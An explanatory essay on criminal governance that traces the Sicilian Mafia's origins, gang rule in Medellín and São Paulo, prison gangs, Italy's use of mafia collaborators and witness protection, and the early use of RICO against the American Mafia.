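Rio's drug gangs enforce rules on favela residents, as gangs do in many other cities, even though this takes time and staff they could use to sell drugs. The classic explanation, which draws heavily on the early history of the Sicilian Mafia, is that criminal groups govern where the state doesn't. In Latin America, however, gangs often govern neighborhoods that the police can usually enter at will.

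### The Mafia as a seller of protection

*Sicilian Mafia* (Gambetta, 1993) describes the Mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection. Its customers can't rely on the courts or on each other. Gambetta's essay *Mafia* (2000) gives the example of a coachman in Naples who complained in 1863 that he had bought a useless horse. The local camorrista (the Neapolitan version of a mafioso), who used to check sales at the horse market and take a tip from both buyer and seller, was in jail.

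Suppose a sound horse is worth 100 to a buyer and 80 to its owner, a bad horse is worth 20 to anyone, and half the horses for sale are bad. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 60, so the owners of sound horses won't sell. If a mafioso guarantees a sound horse, it can sell for 90, and buyer and seller each gain 10. Together they can pay him up to 20 without ending up worse off. Honest courts would provide the same assurance, but Sicilians had distrusted theirs since at least the sixteenth century.

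The mafioso also has a reason to keep people distrustful. If he vouched for every seller, buyers and sellers might learn to trust each other and stop paying him. So he vouches for only a few, and sometimes he helps them cheat a stranger. The coachman himself had once sold a blind horse as a good one with the camorrista's help. Sellers the mafioso doesn't vouch for then need a protector too, or have to become violent themselves. People who hate the Mafia are also more likely to emigrate, which leaves fewer opponents behind. Gambetta calls the result a "turbulent equilibrium", in which individual clans rise and fall but a mafia always re-emerges.

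Scalia (2016), in *Crime, Networks and Power*, objects that the protection thesis neglects the Mafia's political, social and cultural sides. But Gambetta does discuss politics in his essay, arguing that democratic parties needed the votes mafiosi controlled, while the Fascist dictatorship didn't need them and was able to partly suppress the Mafia.

### Sulphur, lemons and peasant revolts

If the protection thesis is right, the early Mafia should have been strongest where people had valuable goods that were easy to steal. Economists have tested this with data from Cutrera, a police inspector who in 1900 graded the Mafia's strength in most Sicilian towns on a four-point scale.

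In *Poor Institutions, Rich Mines*, Buonanno, Durante and colleagues found a link between sulphur and the early Mafia that holds even in comparisons of nearby towns. Miners had to guard their ore from each other, which helps explain the link. They usually got paid for the ore only once a week, and a day's ore was worth two or three times a day's wage. In 1883 the authorities discovered the Brotherhood of Favara, the first mafia-type organization on record. A court convicted 107 members, 72 of whom worked in the sulphur industry. They belonged to two factions that had fought over the market for protecting the industry.

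The evidence on lemons is less clear. Lemon trees take years to bear fruit, need constant watering and are easy to vandalize. Dimico and colleagues found more Mafia activity where citrus was the main crop, as Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca (2020) report in *Weak States*. But Buonanno and colleagues found no effect of having land suited to citrus, and they suspect the lawlessness of the mines mattered more than the value of the exports. They also believe the lemon study misread its main source, an 1885 inquiry, by treating magistrates' ratings of whole districts as ratings of single towns. Their own measure has a weakness too, because land can be suited to lemons without anyone growing them there. Many historians still place the Mafia's origins among the citrus groves around Palermo.

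Studies of land ownership also conflict. Bandiera argued that the Mafia benefited when large estates were divided among many owners, while a later study of more districts found the Mafia where holdings were larger.

Acemoglu and colleagues showed that landlords' fear of their own workers helped the Mafia spread into the countryside. A drought in 1893 cut the wheat harvest to about half its usual size, and peasants protested to demand higher wages and land. They belonged to the Peasant Fasci, part of Italy's first mass socialist movement. The government did little at first, but mafiosi shot at demonstrators. By 1900 the Mafia was stronger where the drought had been worse, and rainfall in other years had no such effect. These landlords wanted to suppress the peasants, which is a different service from guarding lemons or guaranteeing horses.

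The researchers also used the drought to estimate the Mafia's later effects on towns. They found that the Mafia lowered literacy and the provision of public services in the early twentieth century and concentrated votes on fewer candidates. Most of these effects were weaker by the 1960s to 1980s, but the effect on political competition remained strong. These estimates are reliable only if the drought's long-run harm to towns came entirely through the Mafia. But a drought this severe could also have kept children out of school by impoverishing their parents, even if ordinary rainfall had no effect. If the estimates are right, the Mafia helped preserve the weak local government that had attracted it.

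### What gangs gain by governing

Lessing defines criminal governance as "the imposition of rules or restrictions on behavior by a criminal organization". The definition includes rules for a group's own members, but the term here means rule over people outside the group. It excludes pure extortion, in which the only rule is to pay. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, he writes that where criminal groups govern, the state may be negligent or distant but is never entirely absent.

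The most detailed evidence comes from Medellín. For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups there. Nearly every low- and middle-income neighborhood has a *combo*, a gang that typically has 15 to 40 paid members and controls a few blocks. Most combos stop thefts, break up fights, collect debts or settle quarrels between neighbors, and many charge for it. The usual fee is about $1 a week for a resident and $2 for a business, or roughly 3 percent of the business's profits.

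Drug sales bring in far more, and several leaders said they govern mainly to protect those sales. A quiet street gives the police less reason to visit. Leaders also believed that residents who feel well treated will keep silent, hide gang members and warn them when the police are coming. The combos' pricing partly fits this account, since they avoid charging grocers who seem likely to report them but demand heavy fees from bus lines and delivery drivers from outside the neighbourhood.

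Ruling a neighborhood may also bring in recruits. Combo leaders usually grew up in the gang. Tobón, Sviatschi and Cabra-Ruiz write in *Organised Crime* (2025) that children around criminal groups may come to see crime as better paid or more respected than a low-wage job. But this could happen wherever a gang is present, even if it doesn't govern.

In *Criminal Governance in Latin America*, Uribe, Lessing and colleagues (2025) used a 2020 opinion survey of 1,000 to 1,200 people in each of 18 countries to estimate how many people live with criminal governance. Respondents said whether there were criminal groups where they lived and, if so, what the groups did. Fourteen percent of all respondents said the groups kept order or reduced crime, with national figures from 5 to 26 percent. This corresponds to 77 to 101 million people, or 67 to 90 million after adjusting for unrepresentative samples.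 The survey didn't cover Haiti, where gangs are the de facto government in much of the capital.

These numbers are rough. The question referred to the respondent's "municipality or neighborhood", so some people may have reported a gang on the other side of the city. But interviewers had trouble entering areas under strong gang control, and some residents probably kept quiet. Uribe and colleagues think the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. It counts people who live near criminal governance, not all of whom have to obey it.

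People living near a criminal group were more likely to say that it governed if their area had more police stations, schools and other public institutions. One would expect the reverse if gangs only filled gaps left by the state. But economic growth could attract both gangs and public services, or governments could send more police to places where gangs already rule.

### Medellín's new district borders

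A 1987 border change in Medellín allows a better test. The city council divided six large districts into 16 smaller ones. Police stations and the city's offices for settling disputes each served one district, so some blocks now relied on a station farther away than the one serving blocks just across the new border. The median difference was about 400 meters. Being close to a station mattered more as the city hired more police, from 1.4 officers per 1,000 residents in 1983 to 3.6 in 2017.

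In 2019, Blattman and colleagues surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. They asked how often the state and the combo responded to 17 problems, such as robberies, drunken fights and unpaid debts. They then compared about 560 pairs of blocks on opposite sides of the new borders. Being 400 meters closer to the state had these effects:

| Measure | State | Combo |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to disputes and disorder | +11% (not significant) | +24% |
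| Ease and speed of contact | +12% | +18% |
| Trust, fairness and satisfaction | +1% (not significant) | +5% (not significant) |

If more policing simply crowded gangs out, combos should have governed less on the blocks closer to the state, but they governed more.

The researchers explain this with a model in which a gang decides how much governance to supply. If the state supplies one more unit, the gang changes its own supply by

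(λπ − γ)/(2β − δπ)

Here γ is how readily residents replace the gang's services with the state's, β is how fast the price of protection falls as the gang supplies more, and π is the gang's potential income from drugs and other business. λ is positive if a stronger state makes governing more useful for protecting that income, and δ is negative if each further unit of governance protects less than the one before. If β = 1, γ = 0.5, λ = 0.01 and δ = −0.01, a gang with no such income responds to a stronger state by reducing its governance by 0.25 units, consistent with the crowding-out argument, while a gang with an income of 100 increases its governance by 0.17 units.

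The survey supports the idea that drug money plays a role. The researchers used older data to predict which blocks would be close to lucrative drug markets. On those blocks, combos governed much more if the state was closer, while on blocks far from such markets the state's distance made almost no difference. The model fits less well in another respect, because in its simplest version λ is positive only where the gang already governs more than the state, and residents reported this in just 31 percent of neighborhoods.

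The study also can't show that more policing increases gang rule across the whole city. Most combos' territories cross the new borders, so the results mainly show where a combo concentrates its effort. It may do more near the police station and less a few streets away. No block-level data on gangs exist from before the reform, so the comparison assumes that the council didn't draw the borders around gang territories. Still, gangs continued to govern in areas that had been closer to a growing police force for three decades.

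In a separate experiment, Medellín increased its civilian presence in dozens of small neighborhoods for two years. Gangs didn't retreat there either, but this is weak evidence against crowding out because, on average, residents saw no improvement in state services.

Police pressure and gang rule can support each other. The threat of raids gives gangs a reason to keep the streets quiet, and quiet streets keep the police away. Blattman and colleagues expect this in "semi-strong" states, which can threaten gangs but not eliminate them. Reducing the gangs' drug income would weaken them, but it would also give them less reason to treat residents well. The researchers suspect this is why El Salvador's gangs, which had little retail drug trade to protect, provided so little order. According to Tobón and colleagues, those gangs feared informants and so kept residents from commuting to better jobs.

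### How prison gangs gain power over the street

The state should have more control over people in prison than anywhere else, yet gangs govern many prisons. The political economist David Skarbek explained this in *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), using evidence mainly from California. For about a century, California's prisons had no lasting gangs. Inmates followed an informal code that required them to pay their debts and never inform on each other. Anyone who broke it got a bad reputation, and other inmates shunned or attacked him.

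This works only if inmates know each other's reputations. California had about 24,000 prisoners in 1980 and more than 160,000 by 2000. A drug dealer in a prison with 4,000 inmates can't know which of them pay their debts, but he can know the reputations of half a dozen gangs. If a customer doesn't pay, his gang has to cover the debt or punish him, because otherwise nobody will sell to its other members on credit. Inmates therefore need to belong to a group, and gangs end up settling disputes and collecting debts.

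Skarbek's best supporting evidence is that California's women's prisons, which hold far fewer people, still rely on something like the old code. But women's prisons are also less violent for other reasons. The timing in men's prisons is also an imperfect fit, because the Mexican Mafia, the state's first major prison gang, formed in 1957, long before the prison population grew fastest. The number of prisoners is only part of Skarbek's explanation, as he also cites inmates who were younger, more violent and more ethnically divided than before.

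Control of a prison gives a gang power over people who are still free. Many Latino street gangs in Southern California pay the Mexican Mafia a share of their drug income because their members expect to be locked up with it. Suppose a dealer has a 30 percent chance of going to jail this year, where he would get a beating for not paying, and he considers the beating as bad as losing $20,000. He should be willing to pay up to $6,000 to avoid that risk. If the police double his chance of going to jail, he should be willing to pay up to $12,000. Mass arrests can therefore increase a prison gang's income, unless the state also takes control of the prisons.

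The PCC has taken this further than any American gang. It formed in 1993, a year after police killed 111 prisoners while putting down a riot at Carandiru, a São Paulo prison. In May 2006, it organized revolts in more than 70 prisons while its members outside attacked police officers. In São Paulo's poor neighborhoods, it banned killings it had not approved and held trials to settle disputes.

São Paulo's homicide rate fell by more than two-thirds in the decade after 1999. Uribe and colleagues say the PCC helped turn Brazil's murder capital into one of its safest cities. A study by Biderman and colleagues, which Tobón and colleagues review, found that control by a single gang significantly reduced violence. Events elsewhere in Brazil support this finding. After the PCC fell out with the Red Command in 2016, fighting between the PCC and rival gangs killed more than 100 prisoners in January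 2017 alone.

State officials prefer to credit better policing for the decline in killings. São Paulo had improved its homicide investigations and crime mapping, Brazil tightened its gun laws in 2003, and the share of young men in the population was falling. The decline also began before the PCC controlled most of the city's poor districts. Biderman and colleagues relied on the PCC's arrival in different neighborhoods at different times. This method can show that the PCC reduced killings locally, but not how much of the citywide decline it caused. The PCC most likely contributed to a decline that was already under way.

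Medellín has had a similar criminal peace since 2013, when two large criminal confederations agreed not to attack each other. Tobón and colleagues credit this pact with lowering the homicide rate to about 12 per 100,000 by 2024. They also warn that such deals make it easier for criminal groups to exploit residents. During a gang truce in El Salvador in 2016, violence fell but extortion rose by 20 percent.

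### Consent, dependence and fear

Gang leaders in Medellín like to say that their neighbors love them. Residents may cooperate with a gang because they believe it has a right to rule, because they need its services, or because they fear it. The 2019 survey has some evidence on each of these motives.

Few residents fully accept the combos' authority. On a scale from 0 to 1, residents' average trust in the combo was 0.36, compared with 0.57 for the state. Among businesses, 89 percent disapproved of the security fee. Only 27 percent thought the fee was too high, however, while 54 percent thought the city's taxes were. Many owners evidently objected more to a gang collecting the money than to the amount.

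Dependence is more widespread. Only 46 percent of respondents agreed that their neighborhood would be better off without the combo. Some of the rest were happy with its work, and others feared what would happen if nobody replaced it. City offices close at night and on holidays, but the combo is always there, and residents rated it as quicker and easier to reach than the state. They also said it stepped in more often than the state when someone refused to pay a large debt.

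Fear is common too. About half of respondents expected threats or assaults if someone refused to pay the fee, while the rest thought the combo would only stop protecting that person. A survey experiment found no sign of systematic underreporting on sensitive questions, although fear could make people hide their views from an interviewer.

The border comparison does not support the combo leaders' view that good service earns loyalty, although residents did think better of combos in neighborhoods where combos governed more. Combos governed 24 percent more on blocks closer to the state, without a clear gain in trust or perceived fairness. Near drug markets, being closer to the state lowered residents' opinion of both the combo and the state. Blattman and colleagues suggest that leaders overestimate how much loyalty they gain, or that governing only offsets some of the anger about drug sales.

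The PCC seems to get more consent from its own members. Lessing and Graham Denyer Willis examined hundreds of documents that the authorities had seized from the gang. They found detailed records of debts and misconduct, and punishments that were overwhelmingly nonviolent. They argue that fair procedures lead members to obey voluntarily. But a suspended member knows what the gang can do to him in prison, so mild punishments may work partly because harsher ones are available.

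The Sicilian rule of silence, omertà, has the same ambiguity. Fear of violence keeps witnesses quiet, and their silence makes violence safer for the Mafia, so Gambetta considers it impossible to say whether people keep silent out of faith or fear. The difference matters to a government that wants witnesses to talk, because working courts and public offices that stay open may win over people who merely depend on a gang, but frightened witnesses first need protection from it.

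## How collaborators broke the rule of silence in Italy and the United States

Omertà, the rule of silence, matters most for the Mafia's own members, because they know who gave the orders. A boss usually has a murder committed by telling a subordinate, who tells the gunmen. Nobody writes anything down, so police who catch a gunman can usually convict only the gunman. A collaborator, meaning a member who testifies in return for a lighter sentence and protection, can connect the murder to the boss. Italians call collaborators *pentiti*, or penitents.

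### Why silence is fragile

Every member knows enough to convict others. Suppose 20 members know about a murder and each has a 5 percent chance of talking, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 36 percent. To survive, a group has to convince nearly all its members that talking would be a terrible choice.

A member who weighs only his own losses talks if

sentence saved > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

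Suppose talking saves a member 15 years in prison, and he considers death as bad as losing 40 years. If the group has a 50 percent chance of killing him for talking, his expected loss is 20 years, so he stays silent. If the state can hide him well enough to reduce that chance to 10 percent, his expected loss falls to 4 years, so he talks.

Harsh sentences do little to persuade members to collaborate if courts rarely convict. A collaborator has to confess his own crimes, while a silent defendant may go free. Suppose a member faces 20 years if convicted, or 5 if he collaborates. Collaborating saves him 15 years only if he is otherwise certain to be convicted. If the chance of conviction is 40 percent, he can expect to serve 8 years on average by staying silent, so collaborating saves him just 3, which isn't worth even a 10 percent risk of death. But each collaborator makes it easier to convict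 the others, so a few can lead many more to collaborate.

Italian courts seldom convicted mafiosi before the 1980s. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino et al., 2013) describes a trial of 114 defendants that ended in ten convictions. At another trial, which began in 1969, the court acquitted all 64 defendants, who came from the town of Corleone. Evidence had been tampered with, prosecutors had no collaborators, and few outsiders would risk their lives by testifying.

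### Buscetta and the Maxi Trial

In the early 1980s, a faction from Corleone under Salvatore "Totò" Riina fought the older Palermo families for control of the Mafia. Hundreds of people died, including two sons and several other relatives of Tommaso Buscetta, a prominent Palermo mafioso who had fled to Brazil. Brazil extradited him to Italy in 1984, where he began talking to the magistrate Giovanni Falcone. Riina's killings had weakened the threat that enforced omertà, because Buscetta's enemies wanted him dead whether he talked or not. Acconcia and colleagues also suggest that the losers of an internal war may collaborate to get revenge.

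Buscetta described the Commission, a body of leading bosses that settled disputes and made the Mafia's most important decisions. His account allowed Falcone to argue that Cosa Nostra was a single organization and that its leaders were responsible for murders committed on its behalf. A second mafioso, Salvatore Contorno, began to collaborate a few months later. A 1982 law had made it a crime simply to belong to a mafia, so their testimony also helped convict people whom prosecutors couldn't tie to a particular murder.

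The Maxi Trial opened in February 1986 in a bunker the state had built for it inside a Palermo prison. There were 474 defendants, and the charges included 120 murders. In December 1987 the court convicted 360 of them, by Acconcia and colleagues' count, although other counts are as low as 338. It gave 19 bosses and killers life sentences and the rest a total of 2,665 years. An appeals court weakened the verdict, but on January 30, 1992, Italy's highest court upheld the convictions and Falcone's argument about the Commission.

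Buscetta had needed American protection because Italy had no protection program. In 1991, one Italian decree set up a commission to decide which collaborators get protection and a service to relocate and support them. Another reduced a collaborator's life sentence to between 12 and 20 years, and other sentences by a third to a half. Only a few mafiosi had followed Buscetta's example in the 1980s, but more than a thousand have collaborated since the 1991 changes.

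### The bombings and the state's answer

The Mafia had counted on friends in politics to get the Maxi Trial convictions overturned. In March 1992 it murdered Salvo Lima, the politician it had most often asked for help in Rome, according to Buscetta. On May 23, a bomb under the motorway near Capaci killed Falcone, his wife and three bodyguards. On July 19, a car bomb in Palermo killed his colleague Paolo Borsellino and five bodyguards. The following year, bombs in Florence and Milan killed ten people, and others damaged two churches in Rome.

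The government sent thousands of soldiers to Sicily and extended a strict prison regime, named 41-bis after an article of the prison law, to mafiosi. Prisoners under 41-bis live in near isolation. They normally get one family visit a month, behind glass and under surveillance. The regime is mainly meant to stop bosses from giving orders, but it also makes each year in prison harder to bear, which gives prisoners more reason to want a shorter sentence. Critics say this amounts to coercing testimony. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted the regime in principle, but it ruled in 2018 that Italy had violated the rights of the boss Bernardo Provenzano by renewing it when he was gravely ill.

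The bombings look like what Lessing calls violent lobbying, because the Mafia wanted an end to 41-bis and a weaker collaborator law. In late 1993 the justice minister let 41-bis lapse for more than 300 prisoners. Prosecutors later accused senior police officers of passing the Mafia's threats to the government, but Italy's highest court cleared them in 2023. Both laws survived, so the Mafia gained far less than Pablo Escobar did when Colombia prohibited extradition.

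Collaborators helped the police catch the bombers. Baldassare Di Maggio, a mafioso who feared that Riina would have him killed, helped them find Riina in January 1993. Santino Di Matteo, who had taken part in Falcone's murder, began to talk that June and named the others. In November the Mafia kidnapped his 12-year-old son, Giuseppe, to make him retract. It held him for more than two years, then strangled him and dissolved his body in acid. Collaborating can therefore endanger a person's family, and Italy protects relatives too. At the end of 2024 it was protecting 707 collaborators and 2,134 of their relatives, according to the Interior Ministry's *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2025). It spent about €52 million on them that year, or less than €20,000 a person.

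Provenzano, who took over the Mafia once Riina and his closest allies were in prison, stopped the attacks on the state. He sent his orders on small typed notes, avoided telephones and preferred extortion demands that victims could afford. Police found him near Corleone in 2006, after more than 40 years in hiding. His strategy fits Lessing's theory of conditional repression, since the state had reacted far more harshly to the bombings than to ordinary extortion. His low profile also makes it hard to tell how much the Mafia had weakened.

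### Valachi, Gravano and American witness protection

The American Mafia's silence broke in a similar way. Joseph Valachi, a low-ranking member in New York, was in prison for drug trafficking when he became convinced that his boss, Vito Genovese, wanted him dead. In 1962 he beat another inmate to death, mistaking him for a mafioso, and faced a possible death sentence. The next year he described the organization to a Senate committee on television. His testimony had few direct results in court, but it showed the public and the police how the Mafia's families and ranks were organized.

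Congress authorized a witness protection program in 1970, in the same act as RICO, a law against running an organization through a pattern of crimes. The US Marshals Service gives witnesses new names and moves them to other parts of the country. The Service says that no witness who followed the program's rules has been killed. That record excludes witnesses who leave the program or break its rules, so it overstates how safe the average collaborator is.

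The program's most famous witness was Salvatore Gravano, the second-in-command of New York's Gambino family. The family's boss, John Gotti, had beaten earlier prosecutions, one with the help of a bribed juror. After the two men were arrested in 1990, Gravano heard FBI recordings in which Gotti blamed him for murders. He agreed to testify and admitted to a role in 19 killings. In 1992 a jury convicted Gotti, who died in prison. Gravano was sentenced to five years. He later left the program, and police in Arizona arrested him in 2000 for running a drug ring.

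### Testing the effect of leniency

It might seem obvious that a state gains by rewarding collaborators, but leniency also makes a life of crime less risky. Acconcia and colleagues modeled this trade-off. A boss hires a soldier to commit a crime, and if an investigation follows, the soldier talks when

(1 − φ)S + L < qS + θ

S is the soldier's full sentence, φ is the share of it that the state removes if he collaborates, and L is the expected harm from retaliation. q is his chance of conviction if he stays silent, and θ is the harm to him from the trial itself, such as fear. With the earlier figures of a 20-year sentence, a 75 percent discount and a retaliation harm of 4, a soldier who does not fear the trial (θ = 0) talks if his chance of conviction is above 45 percent.

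The boss has to pay the soldier enough to make up for the risk. Suppose the police investigate half of such crimes, and courts convict 90 percent of silent soldiers. Without leniency, the soldier wants compensation for an average of 9 years in prison. With leniency, he expects to collaborate if caught and wants compensation for the equivalent of only 4.5 years, including the danger of retaliation. He is therefore cheaper to hire, but the boss is in more danger. If testimony raises the boss's risk of conviction after an investigation from 10 to 80 percent, and his sentence would be 30 years, his expected prison time rises from 1.5 to 12 years. Including the soldier's compensation, his total burden rises from the equivalent of 10.5 years to 16.5.

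If testimony were weak and the same discount raised the boss's risk to only 30 percent, his total cost would fall to 9 years and he would order more crimes. A discount of just over 30 percent would also make this soldier talk and would barely reduce what the boss must pay him, but a legislature can't set a separate discount for each soldier. In the model, the best discount is larger when retaliation is more severe or when corrupt officials protect the boss. For a very loyal group, it can be best to pay collaborators as well as spare them punishment.

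Mafia murders in Italy had risen to 719 by 1991, about half the number of other intentional murders. By 2007 they had fallen to 119, about a fifth of the number of other intentional murders. Bank robberies, which usually have nothing to do with mafias, increased during the 1990s. Prosecutors also brought more cases for mafia membership relative to the number of crimes police reported. This ratio jumped in 1992 and eventually reached about two, while the ratio for ordinary criminal associations stayed near one.

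These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the collaborator law, as Acconcia and colleagues partly acknowledge. The 41-bis regime, the soldiers in Sicily and the public anger after the bombings all came within about a year of it. Murders also fell in Reggio Calabria, the heart of 'Ndrangheta territory, where few members collaborated and a clan war had ended in 1991. The researchers also use murders to measure the volume of mafia business, which is doubtful for a group that had decided to avoid attention.

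Their evidence on who collaborates is better. Using data from 2000 to 2007, they compared changes over time within judicial districts, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between districts. In the ten districts with the strongest mafias, fewer members came forward when courts acquitted a larger share of mafia defendants. The decision rule predicts this, because a member who is likely to be acquitted risks less by staying silent. Across all districts, the effect had the same direction but was not statistically significant.

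### False testimony, freed killers and family ties

Rewarding testimony can also encourage criminals to lie. In 1983 police arrested Enzo Tortora, one of Italy's best-known television presenters, after members of the Camorra, the mafia of Naples, accused him of dealing drugs for them. Other inmates also accused him, and in 1985 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. An appeals court acquitted him the next year. False testimony remained a problem after the 1991 law. Several men spent years in prison for Borsellino's murder because of a false confession by Vincenzo Scarantino, a petty criminal. A court later found that investigators had induced him to lie.

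Defenders of the system reply that Italian courts cannot convict on a collaborator's word without corroboration, but the corroboration may be another collaborator's testimony, and several people can tell the same lie. Their strongest reply is the Borsellino case itself, in which the truth emerged after 2008, when Gaspare Spatuzza, a real participant, collaborated and described details that investigators could check. A stricter law of 2001 also gives collaborators only 180 days to tell prosecutors what they know, so that they can't keep inventing new accusations for further favors.

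Another objection is that the worst criminals have the most information to trade for leniency. Giovanni Brusca set off the bomb that killed Falcone and ordered the murder of Di Matteo's son. He estimated that he had committed between 100 and 200 murders. He collaborated, served 25 years and left prison in 2021. Falcone's sister Maria said the news pained her, but that her brother had wanted the law on collaborators and people had to respect it. Some collaborators also return to crime, as Gravano did. Di Maggio went back to his home territory while under state protection and took up arms against his old enemies. The 2001 law requires collaborators to serve at least a quarter of their sentence, or ten years of a life sentence, before they can get most prison benefits. In 2024 the authorities expelled 48 collaborators from the protection program for breaking its rules.

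The system has worked least well against the 'Ndrangheta, which recruits largely among relatives. A member who talks may have to accuse his father and brothers, and no protection program can change that. At the end of 2008, only 95 of the 833 protected collaborators came from the 'Ndrangheta, while the Sicilian Mafia and the Camorra accounted for roughly a third each. By the end of 2024, the Interior Ministry counted 126 from the 'Ndrangheta and 143 from the Sicilian Mafia. The gap narrowed mainly because the Sicilian Mafia's number fell by about half. People also leave the program over time, so these totals don't show how many come forward each year. Still, family ties no longer prevent cooperation as much as they once did. In 2023 a Calabrian court convicted more than 200 people in a trial with dozens of collaborators, one of them from the main defendant's family.

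Many top bosses have never talked. Riina and Provenzano both died in prison without collaborating, despite several life sentences. Under the decision rule, they had much to gain from talking, so the rule leaves something out. Bosses like them claimed to be protecting their status as men of honor, which they would have lost by talking.

### The Sicilian Mafia in 2025 and 2026

KTAR's *Italy's secret anti-mob weapon*, a news feature on the program's first 20 years, credits insiders and asset seizures with "crippling the Sicilian Cosa Nostra". The Mafia's central leadership has not recovered. In 2018 Palermo's bosses met to revive the Commission, but police arrested the man they had chosen to lead it, and two of the other bosses soon became collaborators. In June 2026 the Sicilian parliament's antimafia commission reported, in *Relazione sull'attività svolta nell'anno 2025*, that the Mafia was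 still leaderless and trying to rebuild its governing body.

But the parliamentary commission also found the Mafia well rooted throughout the island. Drugs are its main source of income, and it often buys them through the 'Ndrangheta and other outside groups. It still demands extortion payments, many of them almost symbolic, to show who controls an area. In some places it instead makes businesses hire its people or buy from its suppliers. The clans are mostly at peace with each other. The main exception is Catania, where shootings are frequent.

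Bosses imprisoned in the 1990s and 2000s are now coming home after serving their sentences, often with their contacts intact. Lo Verso (2026) reports in *Palermo, blitz antimafia all'Arenella con 13 arresti* that one of the 13 people arrested in a June 2026 operation in Palermo was a 75-year-old boss who was still managing power and money. Bosses can also keep working in prison, since 41-bis covers only several hundred prisoners. Palermo's chief prosecutor, Maurizio de Lucia, says that mafiosi get a phone within hours of entering prison and run extortion and drug dealing from their cells. According to the anti-usury website messinaantiusura.it (2026), he also says that Kalashnikovs are habitually used to frighten shopkeepers in the province of Agrigento.

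Police keep arresting large numbers of suspects. In February 2025 they arrested about 180 people in and around Palermo in one operation. In July 2026 they detained 15 people in one Palermo district for extortion, weapons and drug offences (Italpress, *Blitz antimafia a Palermo, colpo al Clan Tommaso Natale*, 2026), and two days later they arrested 22 in Catania (LiveSicilia, *Mafia e droga, 22 misure cautelari a Catania*, 2026). In September they arrested another 25 around Catania and Syracuse and seized about €5.5 million in assets (Distefano, *Vasta operazione antimafia tra Catania e Siracusa, 25 arresti*, 2026). These operations show that the police can reach deep into the clans, but also that the clans keep replacing the members they lose.

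Collaborators remain important to this work. *Relazione del Presidente della Corte 2026* (2026), a court president's report from the Messina area, credits many of them with contributing to recent successes against the clan of Barcellona Pozzo di Gotto. Omertà has weakened much less among the Mafia's victims. Investigators told the parliamentary commission that they discover extortion almost only by chance, while investigating something else, and that some victims deny it despite clear evidence until they face prosecution themselves. At the end of 2024, the state was protecting only nine witnesses against Cosa Nostra who had never belonged to a criminal group.

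## How close states have come to elimination: the American Mafia, the yakuza and El Salvador's gangs

Italy weakened the Sicilian Mafia without ending it. The United States, Japan and El Salvador have gone further, and they are the hardest cases for the claim that states never eliminate organized crime. The American Mafia had families in at least 24 cities at its height but has lost most of its power outside the New York area. Japan's yakuza have lost nine-tenths of their members. El Salvador had one of the world's highest homicide rates in 2015 and now reports one of the lowest in the Americas.

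### How RICO works

Before 1970, American prosecutors usually had to convict a mafioso of one particular crime, and a jury trying a gunman for murder might hear nothing about the Mafia family behind him. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) of 1970 made it a crime to run an "enterprise" through a "pattern of racketeering activity". An enterprise can be a company, a union or an informal group such as a Mafia family. A pattern requires at least two crimes within about ten years from a long list that includes murder, extortion, bribery, illegal gambling and fraud. The Supreme Court later ruled that the crimes must also be related and amount to, or threaten, continuing criminal activity.

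Suppose a boss takes a share of an extortion payment in 1979 and approves a murder in 1984. Under the older laws, he might face two trials in different courts, and the extortion might be too old to prosecute. Under RICO, one federal jury can hear about both crimes, along with evidence of the family's ranks and rules that connects him to the men who carried them out. Each RICO count carries up to 20 years in prison, or life if one of the underlying crimes carries a life sentence. If convicted, he also forfeits his interest in the enterprise and whatever he earned through it.

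The government can also sue under RICO without charging anyone with a crime, and it only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. If it wins, a judge can remove people from a business or union, ban them from returning, or appoint outsiders to supervise it. Private victims can sue for three times their losses. Civil suits are especially useful for stopping the Mafia from replacing imprisoned members. When a mafioso who controls a union goes to prison, another can take his place unless a court-appointed trustee is already running the union.

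Prosecutors made little use of RICO against the Mafia in the law's first decade. J. Edgar Hoover's FBI had largely ignored organized crime, according to *Beyond Goodfellas and The Godfather* (2020), a summary of work by the legal scholar James B. Jacobs. Jacobs told the historian Woodiwiss that G. Robert Blakey, RICO's main drafter, was directing a small organized crime institute at Cornell University when Jacobs arrived there in 1975. Blakey used the institute to teach investigators and prosecutors how to apply the law.

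### The Commission, the Teamsters and New York's industries

The Commission was a council of American Mafia bosses that settled disputes between families but did not run the families. In 1985 federal prosecutors in New York charged its members with running the Commission itself as a criminal enterprise, much as Giovanni Falcone was doing with its Sicilian counterpart. Jacobs's *Busting the Mob* counts the Commission trial among the five most important organized crime prosecutions of the modern era.

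The main racket in the case was a concrete cartel. Four of New York's five families decided which company would win each large contract and took 2 percent of its value. Prosecutors also charged the 1979 murder of Carmine Galante, a leader of the Bonanno family. Much of their evidence came from hidden microphones, including one in the car of a boss's driver. The defense admitted that the Mafia and the Commission existed but denied that the Commission had ordered any crimes. In November 1986, the jury convicted all eight defendants. Seven, including the heads of three families, received 100-year sentences.

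The convictions removed many leaders, but the families found new ones. Anthony Salerno, convicted as the boss of the Genovese family, turned out to be a front for Vincent Gigante, who ran it for another decade while pretending to be mentally ill. The civil suits did more to keep the families from replacing leaders. In 1988 the government sued the leadership of the Teamsters, a union of about 1.6 million truck drivers and other workers. The Mafia had helped choose the union's presidents and had used one of its pension funds to finance Las Vegas casinos. The union settled in 1989, agreeing to let court-appointed officers investigate its officials, expel those with Mafia ties and oversee its elections, and to pay for much of this itself. In 1991 its members elected their president by direct secret ballot for the first time.

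Court supervision of the Teamsters, which did not fully end until 2020, removed hundreds of officials but did not guarantee honest ones. Ron Carey, the reformer elected in 1991, lost his post after his 1996 campaign took illegal funds. Jacobs found that court supervision of other unions had mixed results.

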